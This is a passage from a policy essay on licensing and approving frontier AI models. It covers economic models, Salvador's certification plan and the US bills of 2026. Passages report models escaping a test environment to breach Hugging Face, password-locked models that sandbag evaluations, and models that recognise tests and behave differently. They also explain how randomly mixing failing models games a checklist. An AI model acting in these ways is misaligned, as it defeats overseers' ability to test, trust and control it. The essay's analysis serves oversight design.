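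This argument can be extended to the release of model weights, although Ottaviani and Wickelgren do not apply it to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, at a cost. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A regulator could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but the model would remain in use. Approving the release of weights therefore has the same effect as promising not to reopen the approval, even if the law allows the regulator to withdraw it.

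A regulator could therefore reasonably approve a model for use through the developer's servers but refuse to let the developer publish its weights. With a bad state worth −45, approving use through the servers yields 5, provided the developer is compensated for withdrawal, while allowing publication would yield −2. Developers may want to publish weights so that others can study and adapt the model, rather than to escape regulation. If this creates large benefits, *s* is higher and release may be justified, but the regulator has to decide that before the weights are published.

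The regulator could also approve the model in stages, first for access through servers and later for publication. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that conditions on an approval are useful if they still let the regulator learn what it needs to know. Otherwise, they amount to temporarily blocking the product. Server access would reveal some of the model's dangers, but not what people would do with it after removing its safeguards.

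### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A promise not to withdraw a product does not protect a firm from lawsuits. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how approval, withdrawal and liability should work together. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and evidence about it accumulates through costly tests before release and through use afterwards. The firm earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

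The regulator can set how strong the evidence must be for approval and how much bad news leads to withdrawal. The law can also charge the firm for the harm a bad product does while it is on the market. But the firm alone decides how long to keep testing before it gives up.

If the firm receives all the benefits of a good product, it is enough to make it pay for all the harm of a bad one, since it then has the same interests as society. If others share the benefits, full liability makes the firm give up too early on products worth testing. Henry and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how large these outside benefits are:

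- If they are small, the regulator should set the standards for approval and withdrawal that would be best for society if it controlled the testing too. Some liability should then discourage firms from testing unpromising products for too long.
- If they are large, approval should shield the firm from liability, and the regulator should be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal.

So Henry and colleagues recommend a lenient withdrawal standard rather than none, even for very beneficial products. The regulator would again have to keep a promise about its standard. Subsidies for testing would reduce the need for leniency.

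Henry and colleagues think US aviation fits their results, and they judge the outside benefits there to be moderate. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many parts of their own aircraft and rarely grounds a model, while liability plays an important role. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from its first flight to certification. The example is weak support for leniency. 737 MAX aircraft later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and a regulator that had grown too close to the industry would behave in the same way. Henry and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

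### Who looks for the harm

In both models, evidence about a released product arrives without anyone having to search for it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, drop this assumption. Their firm divides its resources between developing a product and looking for harms it might cause, so the more it devotes to the search, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully. They mention OpenAI's team for long-term risks, which the company disbanded without ever giving it the 20% of computing resources it had promised.

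The regulator in this model can act only once the product is on the market. It can investigate, impose a fine if it has proof of harm, or ban the product. Figueroa and colleagues work out which limits on fines, bans and investigation budgets would lead the regulator to make efficient decisions. Under every such set of limits, the firm spends nothing looking for harms.

The firm gains nothing by investigating its product's harm, for a reason that depends on how much harm people expect. If the expected harm is less than the product's total value, an efficient regulator leaves the product on the market while the actual harm is unknown, so the firm can only lose by finding out more. If the expected harm is greater, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is small enough. The firm could save its product by showing this, but it would earn nothing from the product, because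 the regulator investigates as much as it should only if fines take all of the firm's profit.

To get the firm to search, lawmakers have to accept worse decisions by the regulator. They can let the regulator ban products without proof and cap the fines, so that a firm that resolves the uncertainty keeps some profit. This tradeoff is not always worthwhile. In simulations with a product worth 2 in total and an expected harm of 1.49, the firm should ideally devote 40% of its resources to the search, but under the best available rules it devotes none. At an expected harm of 1.65, inducing the search becomes worthwhile and the firm devotes 38%. If the expected harm is smaller than the benefit to consumers, no rules of this kind can make the firm search.

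Requiring approval before release gives a developer a much stronger reason to look for harms, because it cannot earn anything from a model until it provides evidence. Figueroa and colleagues warn that the developer may search too much, at the expense of development, and that placing the whole burden on it wastes the regulator's ability to investigate. The incentive to look for harms also ends once the model is approved. A developer that later discovers a danger in its model could lose the approval by reporting it.

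The model assumes that everything the firm discovers becomes public, so it does not cover this last problem. If firms can hide their findings, compensation for withdrawal also reduces what they lose by reporting honestly. A promise not to reopen would remove the penalty for reporting too, but the regulator could not then act on the report. The regulator could instead require developers, as a condition of approval, to report new dangers, and could withdraw approval without compensation if they concealed any.

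### How well the assumptions fit AI

Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that the regulator knows how likely each outcome is, and their conclusions can be sensitive to these probabilities. In the example with a bad state of −45, the promise causes a loss of 2 if the chance of a good outcome is 80%, but a small gain if it is 82%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. Compensated withdrawal is worthwhile at both figures, so it is the safer policy when the estimates are rough.

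Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a policy that requires no promise. The regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as it learns from the technology's use and from the passage of time. It does not know what the developer will learn or exactly what the developer wants, so it looks for a policy with the best worst-case result. The adjustable cap is one such policy, and the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon, because the cap always follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

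The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about limits on research and development. The regulator raises the limit if learning more is worth the risk and lowers it after becoming more worried. Lowering the limit may force the developer to stop early.

A moving cap only partly solves the problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo still assume a known initial probability that the technology is good. They also leave out investment that the developer must make up front and would lose if the cap stopped rising. With a moving cap, the regulator doesn't have to keep a promise, but a developer with large initial costs might still not invest.

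Reopening an approval also helps only if the regulator sees the harm in time. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator learns everything during the first period, and the harm done by then is limited. If an AI model caused most of its harm in a single event, withdrawing it afterwards would prevent little further harm, and the regulator would have to rely on its first decision.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a limited release to deal with this. The regulator lets a small group use a risky AI system, then decides whether to approve it for everyone or withdraw it. They show that this achieves the best result for society even if developers are too optimistic about the risks and do not reveal their real expectations. Taxes on expected harm would fail in that case because the regulator could not tell how large to make them.

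The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model makes no binding commitment, but this works partly because the model leaves out the costs that would make a commitment valuable. The developer has already designed the system, so the threat of withdrawal cannot deter that investment, and the regulator can withdraw the system completely at no cost. The model allows for harms that appear only in the long run and for risks that a small test may miss. In such cases, the regulator has to make its second decision under uncertainty too.

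Harm can also occur before a regulator approves a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, but recent assessments suggest US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. A regulator that waits for evidence from public use would miss harms of this kind unless developers had to report them.

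Finally, Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider a single firm, while AI developers compete. Figueroa and colleagues extend their own model to two firms competing for the same market and find that each puts less into looking for harms than a monopolist would. In their numerical example, a monopolist devotes 47.5% of its resources to the search. If luck has little effect on who wins, the two competitors devote nothing to it. If luck matters a lot, each devotes about 30%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a monopolist.

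Other companies build on a developer's AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models both the creator of a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses, and lets the regulator set safety standards for either or both. When a regulator withdraws a model, these specialists also lose their investment, as Anthropic's customers found during the 2026 suspension. Compensating only the developer would give the specialists no reason to invest.

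A regulator's decisions depend on how much it cares about each group's losses. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that many competition authorities consider only consumers. Such a regulator would ignore a reversal cost that fell entirely on the firm and would withdraw any product with a negative value to consumers, so a promise not to reopen the approval would matter more to the firm. The firm could no longer protect itself by raising its own reversal cost. It would have to raise the cost to others, for example by making its customers so dependent on a model that withdrawing it would hurt them.

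## Researchers' proposals for licensing frontier AI

The economic models of approval assume that a regulator exists and can judge a product's value to society. Setting up such a regulator for AI first requires working out what it would ask of developers and how it would assess their answers. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for approval by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The plan is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft.

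### From planning a model to monitoring it

The plan covers any model that its developer intends to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and no model had reached it when Salvador wrote. The agency could also include a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design. Developers report how much computation they plan to use, and those planning to exceed the threshold need the agency's consent at each later stage.

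The agency appoints a board of its senior officials and independent machine-learning experts for all but minor projects, and the board decides at every checkpoint. The developer first applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data and the intended uses, and shows that its data centres can protect the model from theft. It also predicts how well the model will perform at set points during training, and prepares safeguards for abilities somewhat beyond those it predicts.

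Developers have good reason to make these predictions accurate. A developer that overestimates a model's capabilities pays for security it does not need, and one that underestimates them may have to stop training, for instance if the model matches the best in the world a third of the way through and is still improving quickly.

While the model trains, the agency would write the acceptance criteria, which Salvador calls the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. Many criteria would come from a standing federal code, like the aviation code, which requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The agency would add special conditions for new features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. If tests during training suggested that a model would be able to browse the web by itself, the agency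 might require proof that the model obeys websites' rules for automated visitors.

A developer can read the federal code and consult the agency before designing the model, but the agency may impose special conditions after the developer has paid for much of the training.

After training, the developer runs the planned experiments and submits the results as they come in. If a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the developer combines several kinds of evidence in a structured argument, much like a small safety case. The agency has full access to the model. It watches some experiments, repeats a sample that it may keep secret from the developer, and can add its own tests.

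If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or seek approval for a narrower use. Once the model meets every requirement, the board still judges whether it is ready as a whole. Salvador does not say whether the board could refuse to approve a model that has met them all.

The approval lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal, including unauthorised internal deployment. It has no expiry date. The agency and the developer keep testing the model with the latest techniques, because new supporting software can make an old model more capable. The developer also reports harmful incidents and near misses.

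A developer that wants to retrain an approved model to fix a safety problem has to tell the agency. Depending on the size of the change, some of the original tests are then repeated, and the model generally stays in use in the meantime. This lets developers fix problems quickly, but the public temporarily uses a version that nobody has fully tested.

After an inspection, the agency can fine the developer, or suspend or withdraw the approval. Salvador would also let the agency order recalls, because a model may behave in new ways once many people use it. But the plan does not specify how serious a newly discovered danger must be to justify these actions, and it does not compensate a developer that has met every condition. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, this is review without compensation, which can deter worthwhile products.

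Salvador argues that any regulator with the power to order recalls is effectively an approval regulator, because it can control releases too. The American reviews of 2026 partly support this. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 that no law required. But a recall power doesn't require the developer to prove anything or give it a decision it can rely on.

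### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would work for frontier models. They argue that approval regulation works because compulsory testing and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. The veto makes companies test properly, and the results let the regulator make an informed decision.

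Drug companies also have a longer-term reason to behave well, because they earn more from new products than from old ones and so will soon need the regulator's approval again. Salvador expects the same of AI developers, whose best models are overtaken by others within about a year. The need for repeated approval gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but the regulator has a similar reason to keep its own only if it wants developers to keep applying. Utility regulators had that reason because they needed companies to build more power plants, whereas an AI regulator under public pressure to slow the technology down might be glad if developers stopped applying.

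Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make approval regulation workable for medicines, and they doubt that frontier AI meets them.

A drug regulator approves a particular molecule and can pool evidence from the thousands of patients who take it. An AI model is easier to alter, since its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to new tools. Such changes may make the model more dangerous. They also make it unclear when it counts as a new product and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another. Salvador proposes approving a particular trained model for listed uses and retesting it after changes. That can work while the developer controls the model, but once its weights are public, anyone can alter it without telling the regulator.

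The companies that create frontier models are easy to identify, but other companies often deploy the models and add their own safeguards. A regulator might want to approve those decisions too, but the companies making them often lack the expertise and model access needed for thorough testing. Doctors and courts help control how people use approved medicines, but similar institutions for AI are only beginning to develop.

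**Measurable risks.** Drug researchers know to look for liver damage and can test enough people to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody can list all the possible harms from AI, and there may be no sound way to estimate the probability of even the known ones. People also tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst possible one. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

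Regulators can observe drug testing more easily than AI testing and development. Hospitals, statisticians and funding bodies all take part in drug trials, so a company can hardly run one in secret. AI developers can test their models without outsiders noticing, and they often keep incomplete records. Close supervision also takes many people. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even for medicines, supervision is weaker after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

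Large training runs are easier to detect because they need so much computing power. Salvador therefore considers secret training a solvable problem, but sees a developer's secret internal use of a finished model as a hard one. A national regulator also has little control over foreign developers, whose models could cause harm across borders.

Approval is easier to run when there are few firms, and the high cost of training keeps the number of frontier developers small. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶-operation threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028. The agency would then have reason to lower the threshold, to catch dangerous models trained with less computation, but also to raise it, to keep applications from overwhelming its staff.

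Salvador proposes to let the agency adjust the threshold and to apply lighter rules to less risky models. This is sensible, but it gives the agency another way to change the rules after a developer has begun to invest.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but that governments could help create them by experimenting. When American drug regulation began in 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but could not require approval before sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists learned how to run better trials. AI regulators could likewise start by requiring developers to register models and report incidents, then use what they learn to design better tests.

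Countries could also learn from one another. European drug regulators, once more lenient than the American ones, became stricter, even though one might expect countries to compete for business by weakening their rules.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a government that learns by experiment may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. The worst risks may therefore need strict rules from the start, although regulators are least able to measure those risks. People also learn little from experiments if nobody publishes the results, and even the criteria in the American review framework of 2026 are confidential.

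Salvador's assessment is closer to theirs than the plan's confident title suggests. Salvador rates five of 12 practical obstacles as "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work. These include writing a complete set of criteria and proving that a model meets them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to prepare for a full approval regime now or let one develop from lighter rules.

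### Which criteria a regulator can enforce

A regulator that knows what it wants may still be unable to enforce it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator that cannot look inside a model and judges it only by a limited sample of its outputs. The regulator announces its rules, and then the provider, which knows its model better than the regulator does, decides whether to take part.

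The rules consist of an entry fee and a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a fixed maximum, depending on the test results. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider expects to earn more than the fee if its model meets the requirement, and no more than the fee if it doesn't. Providers with bad models then choose not to enter.

Suppose the regulator wants models to answer more than 90% of safety questions acceptably. It charges a fee of 90 and picks one question at random. The provider is allowed to earn 100 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. A provider whose model passes 95% of the time expects to earn 95, so it pays the fee. A provider whose model passes 85% of the time expects to earn only 85, so it does not.

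One question is a crude test, but the same idea works with evidence that builds up while the model is in use. In one version, the licence starts out worth the fee, and each result multiplies its value by

1 + λ(*h* − τ)

Here *h* is the result, τ is the average result the regulator requires, and λ is how heavily the provider chooses to bet on its model. If τ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, each pass (*h* = 1) multiplies the value by 1.05 and each failure (*h* = 0) multiplies it by 0.55. On average, the value stays level for a model that passes 90% of the time, rises for a better one and falls for a worse one.

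With such a licence, the regulator would not have to decide whether to reopen an approval, because the formula sets in advance what bad results cost the provider. But the provider has to trust the regulator to stick to the formula after collecting the fee, and the mechanism assumes that the regulator will.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can sort providers perfectly only if the set of failing models is closed and convex. "Closed" means, roughly, that a model exactly on the boundary counts as failing. "Convex" means that a provider cannot produce a passing model by switching at random between failing ones.

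They illustrate this with a test that has three possible outcomes. The regulator bans three patterns of results. In each pattern, a different outcome occurs 30% of the time, and the other two occur 35% of the time each. A provider uses three models with these banned patterns equally often, so each outcome occurs a third of the time overall. If the regulator checks only for the three banned patterns, it licenses this mixture. If it also bans every mixture of them, the provider stays out.

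A provider can usually pass a checklist by randomly choosing between models that each fail it. Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of questions about cyberattacks and more than 90% of questions about biological weapons. Model A passes all the cyberattack questions but only 84% of the biological weapons questions, and model B does the reverse. Both fail the checklist. A provider that sends half its requests to each model, at random, scores 92% on both subjects and passes the checklist.

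No menu of licences can solve this problem. The mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of what A and B would earn from it. If that average is more than the fee, at least one of the two failing models would also earn more than the fee. The regulator therefore has to either let in a failing model or keep out every model whose results look like the mixture's, including a single honest model that scores 92% on both subjects.

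The regulator can keep out all failing models by requiring more than it wants. In this example, it could draw one question on each subject and require the model to pass both more than 90% of the time. The mixture passes both only 84% of the time. But this stricter test would also keep out some models that met the original checklist.

A regulator can enforce a limit on an average if it can observe the quantities being averaged. For example, it can set a minimum for accuracy averaged over several groups of people, but a minimum for the group with the lowest accuracy generally fails the mathematical test for enforceability. Singh and colleagues suggest using the weighted average instead, although a good average can hide poor results for one group.

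This result is more a reason to give regulators full access to the model than to avoid checklists like Salvador's certification basis. Salvador's agency has that access, so it could see if a provider was switching between two models.

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe, such as 1 in 10 million per year, passes the mathematical test because it is a limit on an average. In practice, though, the regulator has to judge models by something that happens more often than catastrophes. Suppose the fee is $1 billion and the only evidence is whether a catastrophe happened that year. To keep out a provider exactly at the limit, the regulator could let even a perfectly safe provider earn only about $100 more than the fee, which would hardly pay for its safeguards.

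### When a measure stops tracking safety

Drug regulators also need evidence that arrives sooner. Carpenter and Ezell explain that for many new medicines, regulators rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For instance, they may look at whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, because finding out whether patients survive takes longer. But a drug that shrinks tumours may not prolong lives if its side effects are severe or the tumours soon grow back.

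A regulator might use the share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses in a test as some evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. But the developer can raise this score by training the model on similar requests, without making it any harder for a determined attacker to get the same help by other means. Once approval depends on the score, developers have more reason to do this, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to safety.

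Volkswagen deliberately did something similar, fitting 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The tests did not reveal this, even though the emissions limit was clear and the laboratory measured emissions correctly. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee told them against superiors' instructions. Salvador therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers at AI companies.

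A developer could cheat in much the same way. Researchers have shown that a model can be trained to imitate a less capable one until it receives a password. Such a model would appear to lack a dangerous ability when the regulator tested it. Secret tests make it harder to train a model for particular questions, but they do not help if the model imitates the less capable one in every test. The regulator would also need to examine how the developer trained the model and check that the released model is the one it tested.

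Criteria can also become outdated even if no one cheats. Salvador notes that AI models master nearly every standard test within a few years, after which the test no longer distinguishes between them. A regulator that promised to keep using such a test would soon be approving models based on results from which it learned almost nothing. To keep its criteria useful, the regulator has to retain some freedom to replace its tests, and developers have to accept some uncertainty about which tests future models will face.

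### Whether companies can make a convincing case

Safety engineers have recently criticised how AI researchers adapt the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to a suggestion that regulators turn arguments from safety cases into fixed standards. Fixed standards would remove much of the method's flexibility, because developers could no longer revise their arguments as the system changes.

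The engineers mainly object that many proposed safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Aircraft engineers justify an engine's safety with both test results and the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the risk of failure. An AI developer would similarly have to explain how it chose its training methods to avoid dangerous abilities or deception, and how it would manage risks until it retired the model. Otherwise, the safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

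Salvador's plan addresses part of this criticism, because the agency would supervise the model from before training until long after release. But approval would still depend on showing that the model meets each criterion, mostly through experiments on the finished model. Evidence about the model's design and training could make the board less dependent on those experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which would establish with great confidence that the risk is very low. He also thinks writing safety cases can distort judgement, and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

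That reply defends the method but does not show that AI companies will use it well. A legal requirement would give them a much stronger reason to try, but researchers would still have to invent the missing methods. If no developer could meet the standard, the regulator would have to refuse every frontier model or accept weaker cases. If it accepted weaker cases, developers would learn that the published criteria were negotiable and have less reason to invest in meeting them.

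### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may recognise a test without anybody intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a laboratory test. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well during tests but not in actual use. In a hypothetical case, a model might show signs of suspecting a test in 96% of the trials of an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to deceive them.

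That alone would not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, since a model may suspect one and still act as it otherwise would. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary use, the tests might even be a fair guide to its behaviour there. But the regulator would have very few of the trials it most wants to see, those in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test.

Test results could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 independent trials of a test. A regulator could then conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, and the regulator could not count those, the regulator could conclude from the remaining 40, with the same confidence, only that the model misbehaves less than about 7% of the time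 when it does not suspect a test.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the 40 trials might differ from ordinary use in other ways, and a model might suspect a test without revealing it. Ignoring the other 960 completely is probably too pessimistic, since a model that misbehaved in them would clearly be unsafe, though good behaviour under suspicion is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

More trials of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model could recognise those too. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or study the model's internal workings for signs that it is hiding something. Carpenter and Ezell mention both as ways to supplement tests of behaviour, but note that it was still unclear how much researchers could learn from the internal workings of large models.

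An approval based mainly on test behaviour assumes that the model will behave similarly in use, which the regulator cannot fully check beforehand. The regulator could state this assumption in the approval and collect evidence about it after a limited release. It could also specify which differences between tests and actual use would allow it to reopen the approval. The developer would then know why it might lose the approval, but would still bear the risk that its model behaved differently once people relied on it.

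## Laws proposed in the US and Britain in 2026

By December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law on the release of frontier models. American lawmakers had introduced or drafted several bills, most after the government shut off two Anthropic models in June and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Nearly all of these bills would let a developer release a model without approval but give someone the power to block it. They differ in who would hold that power and how much the law would limit its use.

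### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. Two more members from each party joined them, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It would require them to publish a report on each new model, including any assessment of catastrophic risk, by the day they release it, but nobody would have to accept the report before the release.

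The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The think-tank publication Policy Gradients points out that this verifier judges whether the precautions are good enough, while smaller developers need only an audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The verifier also covers internal deployment and reports at least every six months.

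The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, but gives no figure for how much more. The verifier proposes its own benchmarks when it applies for a licence, and a new under secretary for AI security decides whether they are adequate. A developer could read rules on what its safety framework must contain before spending money, but it would learn how a verifier weighs benefit against risk mostly from experience.

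A favourable report gives the developer no legal protection, and an unfavourable one does not stop the developer from running the model. The bill fines developers for withholding access or reports, but not for running a model whose precautions the verifier considers inadequate. If a verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, "in light of new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes", it must report this within seven days. These conditions are the closest thing to a list of grounds for reopening an approval, and they sensibly require that something has changed. But a verifier can lose its licence if it passes a model, gives no warning, and the model turns out to be inadequately protected, so it risks more by standing by a favourable finding than by reversing one.

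The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now but allow the harm to be years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

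The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A model could thus be suspended for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order.

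Under the bill, an order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met, and answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. In June, members of Congress had to write to the Commerce Department to ask what standard it had applied to Anthropic and what would end the restriction. The bill would make the department answer those questions when it issued an order. The department could not issue a second provisional order against the same use of a model unless the facts were materially different, so it could not do so just because it had changed its mind.

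Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington then hears the case quickly, but it can overturn the order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, which leaves officials wide discretion. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days in June, and a suspension of that length could begin and end under a provisional order without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it. The bill also doesn't compensate developers for mistaken orders.

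Section 8(l), the bill's main promise, would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The promise would bind the Commerce Department's export-control officials as well as outside agencies, so it would address the weakness that the June suspension exposed in any promise made by an AI regulator alone.

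The clause, however, applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who claims to be preventing a smaller harm or keeping technology from a foreign military could argue that it does not apply. The department gave few details in June, so a court would have had to work out its real reasons. The clause therefore protects developers best against officials who openly say that a model is extremely dangerous.

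A smaller promise concerns who is covered. The under secretary can raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but cannot lower them, and any change takes at least 180 days to apply, so a small developer can rely on staying outside the rules while it remains below them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this restriction and predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. The criticism of the restriction is strong, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, and a regulator that cannot lower the computing threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

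### The Senate draft and rival powers to stop a model

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill of their own: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text. Aides told Reuters that developers would have a duty of care that would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the bill, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

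The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The duty of care also makes it hard to promise developers anything. A court could find a company careless even though the government had seen its model and chosen not to block it, unless the law made that decision count in the company's favour.

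The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in emergencies such as a loss of control. Companies that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

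Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that event. It applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

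The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, it would be unclear whether Homeland Security could use its power in the emergencies it was meant for. A promise in one statute also does little to limit Congress itself, which could add the reference or repeal the promise whenever it chose.

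Other bills define dangerous AI by its capabilities. A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and defines frontier models by how well they can perform dangerous tasks, with no threshold for computing power. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. Developers could not train or release new advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The length of this pause is unknown, and a safety case could not shorten it.

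### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft, which Politico reported on 16 October, puts a judge between the government and the developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters the draft was based on the *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals Anthropic published in June. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers companies that develop very large models and either have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation.

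Much of the draft resembles the FRONTIER Act. The developer may pay its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The two differ mainly in what happens when an evaluator finds a serious danger:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; a model that evades control | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; a model that evades its developer's control |
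| Evaluator's deadline for warning the Commerce Department | 72 hours after finding the danger | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
| Who suspends the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Other federal agencies | May not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use |

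Taken literally, Anthropic's draft would allow an evaluator that noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment to wait until three days after the assessment ended to report it. The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when the verifier reaches its conclusion.

The judge's role makes a regulator's promise about standards easier to believe. A regulator that has promised to withdraw only the most harmful products may later be tempted to exaggerate the harm of a milder one in order to withdraw it. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show their evidence to a judge, who did not make the promise, whom voters cannot remove and who gains nothing from a popular decision. The model would stay in use unless they persuaded the judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would stay off the market while the developer argued its case.

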